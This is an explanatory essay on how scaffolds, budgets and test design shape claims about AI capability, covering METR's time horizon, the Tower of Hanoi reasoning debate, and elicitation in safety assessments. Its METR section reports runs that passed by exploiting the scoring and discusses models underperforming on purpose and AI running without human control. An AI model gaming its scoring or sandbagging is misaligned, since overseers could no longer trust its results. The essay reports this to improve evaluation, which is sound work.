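The differences between these cases may depend on what the scaffold supplies. Reminders, retries and workarounds make up for weaknesses that developers can train away. Memory, tools and test results supply information that isn't in the weights, and a better model may make better use of it. Guo and colleagues similarly expect that training agents' habits into the model will change which parts of the behaviour stay in the harness, without eliminating the harness. If so, the benefit of a retry rule should fade within a few model generations, while the benefit of a good memory may last as long as tasks are too long for the context window. These cases can't settle the question because they come from different benchmarks. Testing it would require running the same few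 scaffolds with several generations of models, on tasks that none of the models has nearly mastered.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is probably the best-known trend in AI capability. To calculate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR runs each agent about six times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts success from the time $t$ that a human expert needs. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

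$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{H}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $\beta$ says how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and $H$ is the time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = H$. The horizon is thus a measure of difficulty. It doesn't say how long the agent works, and it doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

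Within one version of the measurement, the tasks, human times and scoring are the same for every model, but the scaffold can differ. For each new model, METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of separate development tasks and picks a suitable one, such as a ReAct loop, its own Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. It also fixes spurious failures and checks that the token budget was large enough. It puts roughly the same effort into getting the best out of each model. This avoids forcing every model into a scaffold that suits only some of them, but the trend therefore includes improvements in general-purpose scaffolds as well as in models.

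A scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by $k$ on every task multiplies the horizon by $k^{1/\beta}$. A one-time improvement therefore raises all later points by the same factor without changing the long-run growth rate, but it can make growth look faster over a short period. Suppose model improvements alone double the horizon every six months, and a better scaffold doubles it once more between two measurements a year apart. The horizon then grows eightfold instead of fourfold, and its doubling time appears to be four months. Over five years, the same scaffold adds one doubling to ten, and the apparent doubling time is about five and a half months. Scaffolds would have to keep improving to keep the trend steeper than it would be from model improvements alone.

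Critics have raised the opposite objection, that the trend misses progress because much of the practical improvement in 2025 came from products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR found that neither product did significantly better than its own scaffolds, but it tested only two models on its own tasks, so the objection could still hold for ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that its human times reflect people with little prior knowledge of the project. A product that helps an engineer steer an agent through a large, familiar codebase could be a great improvement without changing the measured time horizon.

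The trend supports forecasts of how quickly the length of well-specified software tasks that agents can complete will grow, provided a competent team sets up each new model with a general scaffold. Extending the trend assumes that scaffolds will keep contributing whatever they have contributed so far. The most recent part of the trend is also the weakest, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

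### Systems and models in one series

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Its series of results includes both single models and Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built around models. Even if each result is sound, a trend line through them can misrepresent the pace of progress.

If four successive models score 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% alone, and a system built on the third scores 45% before the fourth is released, the best score after each step is 10%, 20%, 45% and 45%. This looks like a breakthrough followed by a standstill, although each model improved on the last by 10 percentage points. A forecaster extrapolating from the first three results would expect far too much of the next model, while one looking only at the last two would conclude that progress had ended.

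The mixed series suits a reader who wants to forecast when any AI system will be able to solve such problems, because a solution counts however the work was organised. The forecast should still account for computation, since a system may use far more per problem than a single model. Measuring how fast the models themselves improve requires a separate series in which every entry has the same tools and limits. To connect the two series, the system's developers can report the underlying model's score on its own under the same limits. In the invented series, the model alone would score 30%, which would show that the system leads it by 15 points.

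A system's lead may also be a hint of what later models will do alone, because developers can train a model on a system's successful runs. In the example, though, the next model gained its usual 10 points and still scored lower than the system.

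## What a failed test says about a model's limits

One success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, provided the grading was right and the scaffold didn't contain the answer. A failure shows only that one model failed in one scaffold with one budget. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored low in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, but the same weights solved nearly everything in the Provider Adapter harness, so the low scores were not caused by a limit of the weights.

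### What zero successes rule out

Suppose an agent fails a task 30 times out of 30. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of 30 failures is $(1-p)^{30}$. The usual 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

Thirty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per run. The true rate may also be zero, and the data can't tell the two apart. The difference matters to anyone who can try more than once. With 20 independent attempts and a verifier that never errs, an agent with a 9.5% success rate would succeed with probability $1-0.905^{20} \approx 0.86$. (A verifier that accepts some wrong answers would undo part of this.)

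If a model fails all $n$ test runs, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ later attempts could still be as high as $1-0.05^{k/n}$, at 95% confidence. To show that a later user is unlikely to succeed, the evaluator therefore needs far more runs than that user will make.

| Failed runs, no success | Highest rate per run (95% bound) | Highest rate over 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
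| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

If the 30 failures come from 30 different tasks, the 9.5% applies to the average over those tasks. The 86% is then only an upper limit, because the successes may all come from a few easier tasks. The 9.5% bound also accounts only for chance. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task needs, every run will fail for that reason, no matter how many there are.

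For rare events, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalizes this to tests for harmful outputs. For any fixed scoring rule, if the true rate is below a minimum set by the safety threshold and the feasible number of trials, finding zero harmful outputs is not informative evidence of safety. A stricter scoring rule can help because it raises the rate by counting more outputs as harmful. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from something other than a larger benchmark.

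### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple drew a much broader conclusion from failed tests in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be enlarged step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to write out every move in one answer of up to 64,000 tokens, without tools.

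Accuracy fell gradually and then dropped to almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly 18.2% of the time with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Near that point the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although most of their token budget was left. Putting the algorithm into the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

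Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. One objection was that the answers were too long for the output limit. At ten tokens per move, though, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, and the 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this in the revised version and suggests that the models deliberately stopped early to avoid an overly long answer, a reason some of them gave in their output. That may explain some of the failures, but cutting a correct list short doesn't introduce wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that for ten disks the first error typically came within the first 100 or so moves.

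Another objection, that the original paper counted unsolvable puzzles as failures, was plainly right. In a second puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists. The revised paper drops these cases and points out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

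Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result is plausible because the program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar puzzle.

### A collapse without a change in ability

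A model's accuracy can seem to collapse as a puzzle grows, even if the model is just as good at each move as before. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.99, however many disks there are. It then completes the puzzle in 73% of attempts with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they switched off random sampling and always took the most probable token. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but not a steady error rate, because the most probable token can be wrong.

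Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the idea on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models. A constant, independent error rate fitted badly. They had more success with the assumption that small errors in the network's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the context, add up until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers: a noise rate $r$, and the number $q$ of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For $q=2$ it reduces to

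$$\text{accuracy} = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. If accuracy is 99% at 100 steps, this gives 68% at 200 steps and 4.5% at 1,000. The fit was good for most tasks, though it failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. For a user who needs the complete list the failure is equally real, but the remedy is different, since a scaffold can correct small errors before they add up.

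### The same puzzle in other scaffolds

The first attempts to find such a scaffold failed. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few Tower of Hanoi moves per call, starting each time from the current position. It still failed from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't have been the whole problem. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, the same model solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but four or five pairs with a boat for three remained hard, so the size of a puzzle is evidently a poor measure of its difficulty.

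In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move per tool call and showed them the resulting position. The models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote out all the moves at once, and they kept repeating the same sequences of moves. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once. The evidence available by October 2025 suggested that neither prompting a model to work step by step nor showing it the position after each move removed the limit.

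A month later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a solution for 20 disks with all 1,048,575 moves correct. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call gave it the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history, and it returned one move and the new position. The scaffold discarded overlong or badly formatted replies and kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

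If a reply is right with probability $p$ and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a vote with a lead of $k$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p=0.999$ and $k=3$, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the run would almost certainly fail. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Errors in suspicious replies tended to occur together, so discarding those replies helped.

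| Study | Model | Procedure | Tower of Hanoi result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Whole list in one answer | 18.2% at eight disks, collapse at nine |
| Lawsen | Several | Write a program | Very high accuracy at 15 disks, few trials |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A few moves per call | Failure from about eight disks |
| Su and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 | One move per tool call, full history | Earlier failure than in one answer |
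| Meyerson and colleagues | gpt-4.1-mini | One move per call, strategy supplied, voting | 20 disks without an error |

In the 20-disk test, people wrote the strategy into the prompt and divided the task into steps, so gpt-4.1-mini only had to carry out instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can plan a million moves, though Meyerson and colleagues note that models usually suggest this strategy themselves when nobody supplies one. But one of the findings that Shojaee and colleagues called most notable was a failure to carry out a given algorithm, and that failure reflected a limit of the agent they tested. Their measurements are still valid as a description of what several 2025 models could write in a single answer, but they don't support a conclusion about barriers to reasoning in general.

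### Three claims that sound alike

Apple's researchers compared their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it, because the teacher wants to know what they understand. The ban is fair if the question is what the network itself can compute. "Cannot without tools" is also the right claim if the model will be used without tools, but failing the test is weak evidence about what an agent with tools can do.

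*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured how large the difference can be in newer models. In its test, a hidden rule turns each row of bits into a single bit by combining many small terms. The model sees the first $g$ terms and 32 rows with their results, and must pick the next term from 220 possibilities. This requires working out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancelling it.

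| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, runs code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Sol solved 88% with code, even counting the four runs that ended in server errors as failures. In a further test, smaller models still had a program that had just worked, and its output, in their context, but they could no longer run code. Their accuracy on the next step fell to the level of guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. They already had a working method, so the failure was in executing it exactly.

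The claim that a model can't solve a problem in one attempt is fair when reliability matters, either because an agent can't undo a mistake or because nobody can recognise a right answer. A program can check a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, so failing in one attempt there mostly indicates how much computation a solution will take.

The claim that a model "cannot under any scaffold tried" do a task comes closest to what forecasters and safety assessors want to know, but it is the least stable of the three because it depends on who tried, how hard and by what date. The claim about carrying out the Tower of Hanoi move by move changed within a month.

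### When a missed ability is the costly error

A developer that underestimates a model's dangerous abilities may release it without the protections it needs, which is more serious than the useful work a company loses by underestimating a coding model. Safety assessors therefore look for an upper bound on what a model could do, and much of their work is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance.

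METR gave a detailed account of this in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run without human control. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then looked for reasons the estimate could be too low.

- *Tokens.* Each attempt could use 32 million tokens, the most METR had allowed in any evaluation. Beyond 5 million the gain was modest.
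- *Scaffold.* METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simple one with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the estimate for Codex was below an hour. The tasks were not quite the same, so this comparison is rough.
- *Broken tasks.* METR read many failed runs of an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something the agent didn't have. Without them, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased, because it examined only failures and so could only raise the score.
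- *Cheating.* Some runs passed by exploiting the scoring. Counting those as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes.
- *Hidden ability.* A model might underperform on purpose. METR found no sign of this in the model's written reasoning, but describes its evidence as weak.

All of these corrections are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also based its conclusion on a pessimistic projection of the trend about six months ahead. The projected horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. This margin makes the conclusion less sensitive to imperfect elicitation. A missed improvement of 30% would not have changed it, though a scaffold that multiplied the horizon by eight might have.

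Part of the evidence came from OpenAI, which assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR didn't verify these statements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. An outside assessor can try many scaffolds but would struggle to find out on its own that the developer has a better one.

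The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models that may pose systemic risks. This includes scaffolds, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning. The elicitation should at least match both what realistic misusers could achieve and the scaffolds and tools the model is expected to be used with. The Code doesn't require developers to try every conceivable scaffold.

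### After the weights are public

A negative finding applies only to the scaffolds available at the time of the test, but the model's weights may remain in use for years. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test when a better scaffold appears, add protections or withdraw the model. Once anyone can download the weights, these steps have no effect on copies already downloaded.

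A new scaffold can improve a model's results after a test, as it did for gpt-4.1-mini on the Tower of Hanoi, a harmless task. Light training can too, and anyone with the weights can do it. In the recursive-scaffold experiment, training equivalent to 48 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, was enough to improve a small open model. An assessor of an open model therefore has to consider what outsiders could achieve with more time and some training, and leave a wider margin for later gains.

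Rules based on training computation miss such gains. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ is below that threshold. If a scaffold gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a benchmark, the agent does as well on that benchmark as a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$, but the training total stays the same. Fine-tuning adds to the total, but an H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 48 hours on one adds less than $2 \times 10^{20}$, or 0.002% of the threshold.

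Such rules are still useful for deciding which models to examine closely. Before training starts, nobody can test the model, but developers know roughly how much computation they will need. Falling below a threshold, however, is no evidence of what a model can't do.

### When to stop trying

If a better scaffold might always turn up, no test could support the claim that a model can't do a task. Unlimited elicitation also makes the claim that a model can do it meaningless, because even a tiny model will produce the right answer by luck given enough attempts, and any model will succeed with a scaffold that contains the solution. Assessors therefore need a rule for when they have tried enough.

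For repeated runs in one scaffold, a statistical rule can decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that ends an evaluation once the estimated success rate is precise enough, which would normally happen early in a string of failures. If the estimate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of its uncertainty range by five before checking precision. With no successes, the range narrows roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so the evaluator needs about five times as many. The extra runs make it more likely that a rare success will appear, but they don't test a second scaffold.

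METR's curve of performance against tokens suggests another rule, which is to stop when more effort brings little improvement. A flat curve is good evidence that a larger budget wouldn't help much in the same scaffold, but weaker evidence about other scaffolds. Shojaee and colleagues found that extra computation didn't enable their models to solve large puzzles. A different scaffold, which used one move per call and voting, did.

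Limiting the scaffold designer's skill and resources helps with both problems. If only someone who could already do the dangerous task alone can write the scaffold, the agent's success adds little danger, except perhaps through speed or scale. Assessors can therefore decide in advance how much skill, time and money the people they are concerned about would have, and ask a team with at least that much to try to make the model do the task. If the team fails, the result supports the claim that those people are unlikely to succeed with this model and today's methods. Assessors should date the claim and test again when new methods appear.

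### What a report has to state

A reader can check a claim about ability or inability only if the report describes the test. Zhang and colleagues, in their call for disclosure of the harness, cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Either number alone, with only the model's name beside it, would mislead. A usable report needs at least these details:

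| Detail | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning effort | Whether two scores belong to the same weights and settings |
| Scaffold version, with its prompts and code | Which steps the model decided for itself |
| Memory settings | Whether the model forgot something it had worked out |
| Tools and internet access | Whether it lacked a calculator, or could look up the answer |
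| Attempts per task, including crashed runs | How high a success rate the failures leave open |
| Selection rule | Whether the model, a vote or the answer key chose the result |
| Budget in tokens, time and money | Whether runs ended because they reached a limit |
| Tasks used to design or tune the scaffold | Whether the score would carry over to new tasks |

In Apple's test, DeepSeek-R1 had no tools or retries, random sampling was on, and each answer was limited to 64,000 tokens. Under those conditions, it wrote a correct list of moves for eight disks in 18.2% of the analysed answers and for nine disks in almost none. Stating the conditions makes the result narrower and much easier to check. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test and then change one setting at a time.
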